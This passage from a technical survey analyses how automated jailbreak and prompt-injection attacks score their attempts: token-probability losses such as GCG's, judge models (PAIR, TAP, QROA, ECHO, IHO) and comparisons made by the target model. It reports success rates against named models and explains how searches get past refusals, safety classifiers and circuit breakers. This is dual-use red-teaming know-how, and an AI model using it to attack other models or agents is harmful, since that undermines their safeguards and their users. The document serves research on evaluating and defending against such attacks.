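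The attack cost under $10 in total because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, but each injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the fine-tuning settings so that customers could no longer keep the model almost unchanged or match a reported loss to a single input. Honest developers use the same settings to control their training, so such restrictions can make a fine-tuning service less useful.

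### Agreeing to begin and doing the task

The main fault of the probability score is in the usual choice of target phrase. Let $o$ stand for a reply that begins with the agreeable opening. The chance that the model does the task is

$$P(\text{done})=P(o)\,P(\text{done}\mid o)+P(\text{not }o)\,P(\text{done}\mid \text{not }o)$$

and the loss measures only $P(o)$. Suppose an attacker gets the mystery chatbot to open with "Sure, here is how it ends" 90% of the time, but it reveals the ending in only one of ten such replies and never otherwise. The attack succeeds 9% of the time. A less agreeable opening that appears in 30% of replies, and leads to the ending in eight out of ten of them, would succeed 24% of the time. The attacker's score nevertheless favours the first prompt.

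Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. They labelled every reply by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the reply was complete and fulfilled the request. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Inputs with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more replies that stopped after the agreeable opening or turned to something harmless, and more than 80% still failed. They then wrote the opening into the reply themselves, which sets its probability $P(o)$ to 1, and let the model continue. Refusals disappeared, but most replies still failed.

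Older and newer models also failed in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but tended to begin with the agreeable phrase and then give an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to correct themselves after such an opening. If so, this widely used score is becoming less useful because defenders also know about it.

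The formula's last term also matters, because a model can do the task without using the chosen opening. Sitawarin and colleagues found that only 6 of their 37 successful jailbreaks of the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the target phrase, so an attacker who judged success by the phrase alone would have missed the other 31. Some of those differed from the phrase by a contraction, and some went straight to the content.

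The loss is still somewhat useful. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found, for attacks on Vicuna-13B, that a high loss usually meant failure, while at low losses successes and failures overlapped heavily. Najmuldeen and Mousavi's results are consistent with the link between high loss and failure. In a version of Llama-3-8B that can stop at several depths, GCG reached a loss three times lower on the full model than on the shallowest version, and succeeded on 28% of requests instead of 2% to 4%. The loss can therefore help an attacker get past flat refusals, but is a poor guide after that.

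Zhu and colleagues still scored attacks by the probability of a target phrase, but they chose the phrase for each model. They picked response openings that the model readily produced and that were often followed by a full answer. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%, so the choice of phrase, rather than the use of probabilities, had caused much of the earlier failures.

Wu and colleagues retested the usual score, the probability of an agreeable opening, in October 2026. They ran the same search on Llama-2-7B with different scores. It succeeded on 8% of 100 requests with that probability, 1% with random numbers, and 59% with a score computed from the whole reply. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of probabilities, because Wu and colleagues had tuned the search to suit their own score and allowed at most 1,000 queries per request. PAL reached 48% on the same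 model using probabilities, though it made up to 25 times as many queries and relied on human labels instead of an automatic classifier.

For an agent, an agreeable opening is an even weaker signal. "Sure, I'll book the Paris hotel" has no effect until the agent calls the booking tool with the right hotel and dates. The attacker could make the exact tool call the target phrase, as in Hayase and colleagues' work on exact strings, but the loss can still mislead. In a call of 30 tokens, for example, input A might make 29 of them certain but give the right hotel's name a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00, while input B gives every token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 3.16. Input A has the lower loss, but if the agent always picks the most likely token, A probably leads it to book another hotel, while B produces the right call every time. The agent may also have to open a page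 and search for hotels before it can make the call, and the probability of the final call doesn't measure progress through those steps.

### Applying the five tests

Failed attempts get clearly different losses. In Hayase and colleagues' search, the losses of the best and worst prompts on the candidate list usually differed by at least 3, a 20-fold difference in probability, though the gap could narrow when the search was making little progress.

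Noise was small by comparison. When they scored one prompt 1,000 times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068, so they saw no need to average repeated readings. The same small variations did affect the finished attacks, and only about 90% of the prompts produced their string again on a second try.

When the attacker wants the model to output an exact string, the loss measures that goal directly, apart from cases like the two hotel inputs. For a jailbreak, a lower loss signals progress mainly until the model starts to agree.

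Obtaining the probabilities of an attacker's target phrase can take many queries. An interface that returns probabilities usually gives only the few most likely tokens at each position, and the target phrase's tokens are seldom among them while the model is still refusing. Sitawarin and colleagues needed two queries per token to recover the missing values. With phrases of about 18 tokens and 32 candidates at each step, 25,000 queries would have allowed only 21 steps. They avoided this by dropping a candidate as soon as its reply departed from the target phrase. Hayase and colleagues cut their costs by about 30% with a similar shortcut.

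The main weakness of a token-probability score is that outsiders often cannot observe it. In March 2024 OpenAI changed its interface in a way that disabled the method Hayase and colleagues had used to recover probabilities, leaving only a much more expensive one. Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities when Sitawarin and colleagues compared providers. An attacker who plants text on a web page never sees the agent's probabilities, even if the interface returns them, and so has to search using a stand-in model and rely on the result transferring to the agent.

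## Scores from judge models

An attacker who sees only text can still score each attempt by passing the target's reply to a judge model. The judge reads the request and the reply and returns a score, which may be a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 10, or a value between 0 and 1. Some judges are general-purpose language models prompted with grading instructions, and others are smaller models trained on graded replies. Because the attacker runs the judge, this method works on any target that returns text and needs only one query to the target per score.

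For the mystery chatbot, a judge might give a score of 1 to a flat refusal, 3 to a general remark about the plot, 6 to a hint about the gardener and 10 to the full ending. A simple search would use only the score and keep the attempt that produced the hint. If a language model writes the attempts, it can also use the text of the reply and ask more about the gardener next.

### A conversation and a tree

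*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which automates the whole jailbreaking exchange. PAIR has an attacking model write a prompt, sends it to the target and has a judge score the reply. If the attempt fails, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacking model's conversation. The attacking model then writes a short assessment of how that attempt compared with earlier ones, then a new prompt. The target sees each prompt without any of this history.

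The judge in the main experiments was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that returns only a verdict. Every failed attempt therefore received the same score, and the attacking model had to get any finer guidance from the target's replies.

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88% of 100 requests, with an average of 10 queries per success, and GPT-4 on 48%, with about 24 queries per success. GCG, by comparison, used around 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 0% against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones, and ran 30 for each request with at most three prompts in each. This allowed at most two revisions per conversation, so much of PAIR's success may have come from fresh starts rather than feedback.

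*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which branches the conversation into a tree. The attacking model writes several variations of each prompt. Before these reach the target, an evaluator model discards any that no longer ask for the original content. The target answers the rest, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Unlike Llama Guard's verdict, these grades can rank failed attempts. Only the ten prompts with the highest grades go on to the next round, and the search ends when an answer gets a 10.

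Mehrotra and colleagues tested parts of the method on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests:

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| One variation per prompt, whole search repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Keeping off-topic prompts wasted queries and could also lower the success rate by letting those prompts fill the ten places. Neither reduced version removed the grades, so the experiment shows the value of branching and of staying on topic, but not how much the grades helped. GPT-4 both guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, but Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand and found the same overall pattern.

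### Learning to predict the score

An attacker can save queries by learning which attempts the judge is likely to score highly. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, did this for suffixes like those that GCG adds to a request. They defined the quality of a suffix $x$ for a request $I$ as the average score over the replies it might produce:

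$$S(x,I)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim G(I+x)}\big[f(I,t)\big]$$

where $G$ is the target, $t$ is one of its replies and $f$ is the judge, a small classifier that returns a value between 0 and 1. The average matters because the target may answer the same prompt differently each time.

A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-token suffixes, so an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them. QROA randomly changes its current suffixes, uses a small neural network to predict each variant's score, and sends only the most promising variants to the target. The judge scores the replies, and the network trains on those scores before the next round. The method also favours variants whose scores are uncertain, because always choosing the highest prediction would leave most possibilities unexplored. This trade-off is known as a bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several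 slot machines while playing them.

The stand-in models that Sitawarin and colleagues used had to resemble the target, whereas QROA's network only predicts a score from a suffix. The network trains on the judge's scores of the target's replies, so it learns little until some of those scores differ, and it also learns any bias in the judge. Jawad and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on models that included Llama-2 and GPT-4.

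### ECHO and the ranking of neighbouring attempts

Wu and colleagues based their attack, ECHO, on the argument that a search's score must distinguish between very similar prompts, because a search works by small edits and mostly compares prompts that differ by a word or two. Suppose two such prompts both make the mystery chatbot open with "Sure, here is how it ends". One reply then praises the author's plotting, while the other describes the final scene without naming the culprit. The probability of the opening can be the same for both prompts, and a yes-or-no judge would fail both. Neither score would then rank the second prompt higher, although its reply came much closer to revealing the ending.

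Wu and colleagues concluded that the score should vary continuously, be quick to compute and depend on what the whole reply provides. They built a scorer, HarmSig, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Three larger judge models scored 29,744 replies from earlier jailbreak attempts, and HarmSig was trained to reproduce their average score, a method called distillation. They used the average instead of a pass or fail label to preserve small differences between replies.

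On 4,460 replies held out of training, HarmSig's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the larger judges' average (1 would mean an identical order) and were off by 0.105 on average. This test compares HarmSig with other judges, so it would not reveal mistakes they all make. The replies also range from flat refusals to complete answers, which are easy to put in order, so the correlation is only indirect evidence of how well HarmSig ranks neighbouring attempts. If two replies differ by 0.05, an average error of 0.105 could easily reverse their order, unless similar replies have similar errors.

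HarmSig also scores only the reply, not the request, so a harmful reply to a different question could score well. The search guards against this by rejecting edits that remove the request's key words.

The main results cover 520 requests on each of five open models, scored by two graders that were not used in the search. HarmBench's classifier gives a pass or fail. StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*) gives a score between 0 and 1 and is meant to distinguish a usable answer from one that just doesn't refuse. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ECHO's best result was an average StrongREJECT score of 0.898 and a HarmBench success rate of 89.23%, taking the best of 25 replies for each request. For the reply that HarmSig ranked first, the figures were 0.780 and 71.92%.

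The best-of-25 score is a fair measure of an attacker who can check 25 replies, but it also gives the grader 25 chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 25 harmless replies 40% of the time. Errors on similar replies are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The other attacks in the comparison had only one reply per request. With one reply per request, ECHO still came first on four of the five models, but on Gemma-3-12B a handcrafted method beat it by 65% to 53% on HarmBench.

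Two people also labelled 200 of the single replies without seeing any scores. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, compared with 71.0% for HarmBench's classifier, and each agreed with the classifier on more than 90% of the replies. This is good evidence that the single-reply results are real, but the check did not cover the best-of-25 figures.

In the comparison on Llama-2-7B, HarmSig, which scores the whole reply, reached 59%, while the probability of an agreeable opening reached 8%. Wu and colleagues also kept HarmSig and changed the search method. Always editing the single best prompt gave 21%. A method that sometimes moved to a worse prompt gave 5%, so with that search HarmSig did no better than the opening probability had.

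Both comparisons used 100 requests on one small, older model, and the 89.23% comes from another model of about the same size. These results don't show that HarmSig's advantage would be as large on a frontier model, or on one behind separate filters. ECHO needed an average of 877 queries per request, and Wu and colleagues never ran the search on a commercial model. A reader who saw only one grader's scores could badly misjudge how well the attack worked. For the prompts Wu and colleagues copied to GPT-5.4, HarmBench's classifier gave a 10% success rate, while the best replies averaged 0.564 on StrongREJECT. The graders disagreed in the other direction about misinformation from Gemma-3-12B, with 97% on HarmBench and 0.534 on StrongREJECT. Wu and colleagues attribute Gemma's results to replies that engage with a request but give little usable detail.

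### Turning scores into preferences

Judge scores can also train the attacking model, so that it carries what it learned on one request to the next. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, call their version Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). The attacking model writes many prompts for each request, the target answers them and a judge scores the answers. A prompt whose answer scored high becomes the "chosen" member of a pair, $p^+$, and one whose answer scored low becomes the "rejected" member, $p^-$. The attacking model then trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization, a standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, which minimises

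$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the probability of prompt $p$ under the model in training, $\pi_0(p)$ is its probability under the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls as the chosen prompt becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. After each round of training, the improved model writes new prompts and the process repeats.

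This formula doesn't include the scores, so once two prompts form a pair, the loss is the same whether they scored 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.7 and 0.3. Scoring everything slightly too high therefore does no harm, but if the judge prefers a certain kind of reply, the attacking model will learn to produce it. If every answer to a request scores near zero, the scores give no basis for preferring one over another.

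Limbach and colleagues tested IHO on a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to output incoherent text when it starts to produce harmful content. With up to 512 attempts per request, IHO succeeded on 62% of the requests it had trained on, compared with 32% for the best of the other attacks. On 40 new requests, the rates were 72% and 25%.

StrongREJECT had scored both IHO's training and these results, so one member of the team labelled a sample of the replies it had counted as successful, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered the success rates, especially on the model with circuit breakers. Across the study, success rates from automatic judging were up to 213% higher than the corrected rates. IHO still clearly beat the other attacks after the correction, so its training had produced real gains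 as well as false ones.

### When most successes are false

A judge model can agree with people on most replies and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, on 88%. It counted 16% of the replies that the experts considered harmless as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones.

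The table applies those two error rates to 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts that really succeed | Real successes passed | Failures passed by mistake | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 | 800 | 85% |
| 10% | 930 | 1,440 | 39% |
| 1% | 93 | 1,584 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,598 | 0.6% |

The judge is equally accurate on each kind of reply in every row. As real successes become rarer, there are more failures for it to pass by mistake. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $t$ the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ the share of failures that it passes, then

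$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{s\,t}{s\,t+(1-s)\,f}$$

GPT-4 wrongly labels 16% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. When only 1% of attempts succeed, that rate would have to fall below about 0.9% before most of the replies it labels as jailbreaks were real ones. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main experiments because it mislabeled only 7% of harmless replies, though it missed 47% of the jailbreaks. At a 1% success rate, switching from GPT-4 to Llama Guard would raise the share of labeled jailbreaks that are real only from 6% to 7%.

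The error rates are rough, because 16% of about 50 harmless replies is only eight. The table may also overstate the judge's error rate at the start of a search, when most failures are flat refusals that a judge easily recognises. As the search gets past refusals, more of the failures look like answers, and the error rate is likely to rise.

### Judges against human labels

Published measurements of judges seem to conflict. Souly and colleagues found that StrongREJECT's scores were closer to human scores than those of any earlier automatic judge they tested, and did not differ substantially from human scores for any jailbreak method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for every judge that relied on a general-purpose one. A judge called JADES agreed best with people overall, and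 StrongREJECT and HarmBench also agreed strongly with them.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The human labellers judged only 1,437 of these (22%) to be harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but its other counts fit 22%.) The labelling rule was lenient, since a reply could count as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if the content was wrong.

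They then gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set. On average the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score threshold did not help much. On the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

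How Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies explains much of the conflict. StrongREJECT had already labelled every reply in their set harmful, so the easy refusals were gone and any harmless replies were that judge's mistakes. Their "coin flip" result therefore describes how well other judges sort replies that one judge has already labelled harmful. It doesn't mean that judges are no better than chance on ordinary replies. But an attack that relies on a judge also ends up with replies that its judge has labelled harmful, so the more pessimistic figures are the better guide to whether its reported successes are real.

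### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

A search can exploit a judge's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 on the mystery chatbot extracts the ending, and that the judge passes every success but also 1% of failures. A search that stops at the first pass will take about 91 queries on average, and ten times out of eleven the attempt that passed will be a failure. More attempts make a pass more likely, so an attack can raise its reported success rate just by sampling more.

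Schwinn and colleagues saw this with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after correction for the judge's mistakes.

Using the judge's score to guide the search adds to the problem. An attempt's score reflects both what the reply provides and the judge's error, so keeping the highest-scoring attempts favors those the judge overrates, and each round then builds on them. JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies best on ordinary GCG attacks, which don't use a judge, and worst on a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores in its search. This is a single comparison on one model, but it is what we would expect if the search exploited errors that judges share.

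Schwinn and colleagues also found that replies from later in a search were not consistently more harmful than earlier ones. They labelled only replies that StrongREJECT passed, so a search could still produce more real successes along with more false ones, as IHO did.

### Checking successes

The most reliable way to correct a judge's errors is to check the outcome itself, as AgentDojo's programs do for the Paris hotel booking. The mystery chatbot's reader can compare its answer with the book. But a verified outcome is a sparse reward, so a red team can use the judge's scores to guide the search and verified outcomes only to decide when it has succeeded. An attacker who needs only one success can read the few replies that the judge passes, but may lack the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, especially if the target gives false answers on purpose.

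When there are too many replies to check, researchers can label a sample and correct the total. Limbach and colleagues estimated the share $\hat p$ of passed replies that were real, and counted a request with $K$ passed replies as a success with probability

$$1-(1-\hat p)^K$$

With the 22% from Schwinn and colleagues' labels, the chance that a request has produced at least one real jailbreak is 22% after one pass, 71% after five and 92% after ten. This is why they recommend collecting several passes for each request instead of stopping at the first. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the requests, but Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were much less accurate on some requests than on others. If the judge is always wrong about a request, all ten passes are mistakes, so the corrected rates may still be too high.

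A second judge is cheaper than human labels and can catch errors specific to the first. It works best if the search never uses its scores. Wu and colleagues and Limbach and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier this way to check their results. A second judge's value depends on the two judges making different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy on replies that all the other judges had misclassified. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed the same, but for three judges it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

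## Comparisons made by the target model itself

A judge model gives two identical refusals the same score, so it can't rank the attempts that produced them. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) ranks them by showing the target two candidate inputs and asking which is closer to a stated goal. The answer is ordinary text, so the method doesn't need token probabilities, a stand-in model or a judge. The attacker can also learn from the comparison without the target complying with either input.

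### Ratings and comparisons

Asking the target to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to respond in a certain way would be simpler, but Zhang and colleagues found that such ratings cluster at a few values, such as 0, 5 and 95. A rating of 95 will usually stay the same when a small edit lowers the real probability from 0.98 to 0.94. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) describes the same clustering in GPT-4, which gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions in 12 datasets.

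The ratings do contain information. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the answers a model rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the stated confidence of four models was off by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, but that rescaling it cut the error to about 3 points or less. Rescaling doesn't help an attacker much, because two attempts rated 95 will still be tied afterward.

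A comparison forces the target model to choose between two attempts. It also needs no fixed scale, so a tendency to rate everything too high affects both attempts equally and cancels out.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested comparisons on ordinary exam questions, using five models and 250 questions from each of 14 datasets. Each model saw pairs of questions with its own answers and chose the one it was more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each question, using rating systems like those used in chess. They then measured the model's accuracy after skipping the questions with the lowest scores, averaged over different numbers of skipped questions. Comparisons beat direct ratings of confidence by 3.5 percentage points on average, ranging from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. Asking for a rating many times and combining the results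 closed about half of the gap, and all of it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These gains are modest, and an attacker's comparisons are harder. The inputs at two steps of a search are nearly the same, whereas two exam questions can differ greatly in difficulty. The target also has to predict its response to inputs it has not yet answered. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when Shrivastava and colleagues hid its answers from it.

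Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the target's answers against its internal scores. This requires an open model, where a researcher can read the probability the model assigns to a label and see whether the input it picked was closer to the goal. The comparisons were accurate enough to guide a search, but the model sometimes accepted a worse input or rejected a better one.

### Climbing by comparison

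Suppose an attacker wants to alter a photograph of a fish in a net until a model that reads images no longer reports a fish. The attacker changes a small patch, shows the model the old and new versions together, and asks in which one the fish is harder to make out. The attacker keeps that version and tries another patch. This is hill climbing, a search that moves only to a neighbouring attempt that looks better than the current one. The table shows four versions with invented numbers.

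| Version | Real probability of "fish" | Label given | Rating given | Result of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.98 | fish | 95 | starting point |
| Patch over the tail | 0.94 | fish | 95 | kept |
| Patches over the tail and the net | 0.96 | fish | 95 | dropped |
| Patches over the tail and the eye | 0.81 | fish | 95 | kept |

Neither the label nor the rating changes, so an attacker who relied on them could not tell the four failed attempts apart. The comparisons show that the tail and the eye matter and the net does not.

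In a real run on a photograph of a fish, the model accepted four of the first six proposed changes. It explained one choice by pointing to a large green circle that hid part of the fish, so the changes in these experiments were not always subtle. Zhang and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, and allowed 1,000 queries per image.

Whether such a search progresses depends on two error rates. Let $p$ be the share of proposed changes that help, $t$ the share of helpful changes that the model accepts, and $f$ the share of harmful changes that it accepts. If all changes are the same size and each one either helps or harms, the average gain per proposal is

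$$p\,t-(1-p)\,f$$

If a fraction $p=0.2$ of proposed changes are helpful and the rest are harmful, and the model accepts helpful changes with probability $t=0.7$ and harmful ones with probability $f=0.1$, the search gains an average of 0.06 steps per proposal. If $f$ rises to 0.2, the search loses an average of 0.02 steps per proposal, even though the model still accepts most helpful changes and rejects most harmful ones.

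### Images, injections and jailbreaks

On 57 photographs, comparisons alone made the models stop giving the correct label in about 5% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The method worked better when it started from images that already fooled open image models. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, comparisons alone succeeded on 26.3% of photographs, those starting images alone on 57.9%, and the two together on 71.9%.

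Making a model report a specific wrong object was harder. Comparisons failed on the Qwen and Llama models, which could not reliably pick which of two images looked more like one thing and less like another. The attack worked on stronger commercial models. The largest improvement was on GPT-5 mini, from 70.1% to 79.0%, or about five more photographs out of 57.

The injection tests used 56 cases in which a model had to summarise, translate or review a document containing a planted instruction. The search changed a string of extra tokens next to that instruction.

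| Target | Before the search | Search using token probabilities | Search using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

On the two OpenAI models, the results with comparisons and with probabilities differ by one case. Withholding probabilities did not stop this attack on the two Claude models, which returned none. An outsider who plants text on a web page can't ask someone else's agent to make these comparisons, so they would still have to search through their own account and rely on the attack transferring to that agent.

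For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues used 50 requests with a limit of 200 queries per request, starting from the handwritten templates of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Target | Before the search | Search using token probabilities | Search using comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
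| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The templates account for part of these results. With a random start instead, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell to 78% and the mean number of queries rose to 27.9, though the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%. Zhang and colleagues also treated an agreeable opening as the sign of compliance, but a reply that opens this way can have little substance.

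Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to attack than the table's last column suggests. If the 30 failed searches each used all 200 queries, they alone would bring the mean over all 50 requests to at least 120, so the reported 79.3 must cover only the successes. Counting the failures, the attack needed about 380 queries per successful jailbreak, roughly 30 times as many as on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

On GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons surprisingly did much better than the probabilities they are meant to substitute for. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable opening may trigger the model's defences, while a comparison looks less harmful, but they did not test this explanation.

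Newer models have since replaced all of these targets, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a model released in 2026. The closest later work, *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), turns comparisons into rewards for a trained attacker. However, it uses a separate model to make the comparisons, and its targets also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Models that cannot or will not compare

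The smallest model in the image tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, always chose the first image, even after Zhang and colleagues swapped the two. A search guided by such a model accepts better and worse versions at the same rate ($t=f$). If the new version is always listed second, the search accepts nothing and never moves. If the new version is always first, the search accepts everything and, with $p=0.2$, loses an average of 0.6 steps per proposal. Attacks using the same model's token probabilities succeeded on 93.0% of the photographs, so the model was easy to fool, but its comparisons gave the attacker no information about which version was better.

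Milder forms of this position bias are common. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts. The model picked the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed almost no position bias.

However, large models can also have a strong position bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose the second about 90% of the time in another. In the median run, the order of the texts decided 40% of the choices. Hill climbing is especially vulnerable because position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for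 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

An attacker can ask each question in both orders and accept a change only if the new version wins both times. If the model chooses by position alone, no change is ever accepted, which at least exposes the problem. This doubles the number of queries, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the model. With the 4B judge, Seo found that choices that stayed the same in both orders were much better than random, while the rest were slightly worse. With the 8B judge, the same rule mostly discarded good choices.

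A capable model may also refuse to make the comparison. GPT-4o mini consistently refused in the jailbreak tests, which left the attacker with no signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could train other models to do the same. But in the injection tests, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o mini than against any other target, because its refusals protected it only where it recognised the comparison as part of an attack.

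### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better and larger models express their confidence more accurately, and that improving a model's capabilities therefore makes it more vulnerable. Their best evidence comes from models of different sizes in the same family. Using comparisons alone, the attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12 of the 57 photographs (21.0%) and the 72B version on 27 (47.4%). The difference of 26 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency for the two sizes of Llama-3.2.

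When the attacker could see token probabilities, however, the larger models were harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 55 photographs for the 7B Qwen model and 47 for the 72B. For Llama-3.2, the success rate fell from 45.6% on the 11B model to 10.5% on the 90B. At least for Qwen, the comparisons became more useful as model size increased. They produced about a fifth as many successes as probabilities did on the 7B model, and more than half as many on the 72B.

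This supports a narrower claim, that a larger model can reveal more to an attacker through its answers, but the evidence is only one pair of sizes in each of two families. The larger model in a pair may also follow the required answer format better or be less prone to position bias, and either would help the attacker even if the model expressed its confidence no more accurately. The Llama figures are also odd, because if the 90B model was more vulnerable to comparisons than the 11B, the attack's success rate on it was above 26.3%, more than twice the rate achieved with the model's actual probabilities. Either the two attacks must have differed in something besides the quality of their signal, or the search with probabilities must have worked poorly on that model.

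Comparisons between other models are harder to interpret. In the injection tests, GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than the larger GPT-4o, while Claude Haiku 3.5 was less vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 extra defensive instructions, because those models were otherwise too easy to attack before the search began, and varied the planted instructions between models. For jailbreaks, the success rate was 100% against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 40% against Claude Sonnet 4. Better safety training could have outweighed any improvement in the signal, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

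Research on stated confidence partly supports the claim. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that larger models were generally better calibrated, though newer ones were not always better and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' ratings were more stable when the wording of the question changed. Such findings depend partly on the measurement method. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better signal can change with how researchers compare them.

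Calibration also doesn't measure what a search needs, which is a model that can tell two nearly identical inputs apart. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a model that is right half the time and always states a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings cannot rank anything. Researchers could test whether the ability to tell similar inputs apart explains why larger models are more vulnerable by keeping the target fixed and having models of different sizes make the comparisons. If a large model guided the search against a small target as well as the small target's own probabilities did, the signal would come from general skill at judging inputs and would depend little on the target's information about itself.

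## Training attackers against agents when success is rare

Some failed attempts to jailbreak a chatbot come closer to success than others. The chatbot may refuse, agree but give none of the requested content, or answer half the question, and most of the signals covered so far measure such differences. Prompt injection against an agent leaves less to measure, because the attacker wants one exact action. In the AgentDojo example, an attack scores zero unless the agent makes the right Paris booking.

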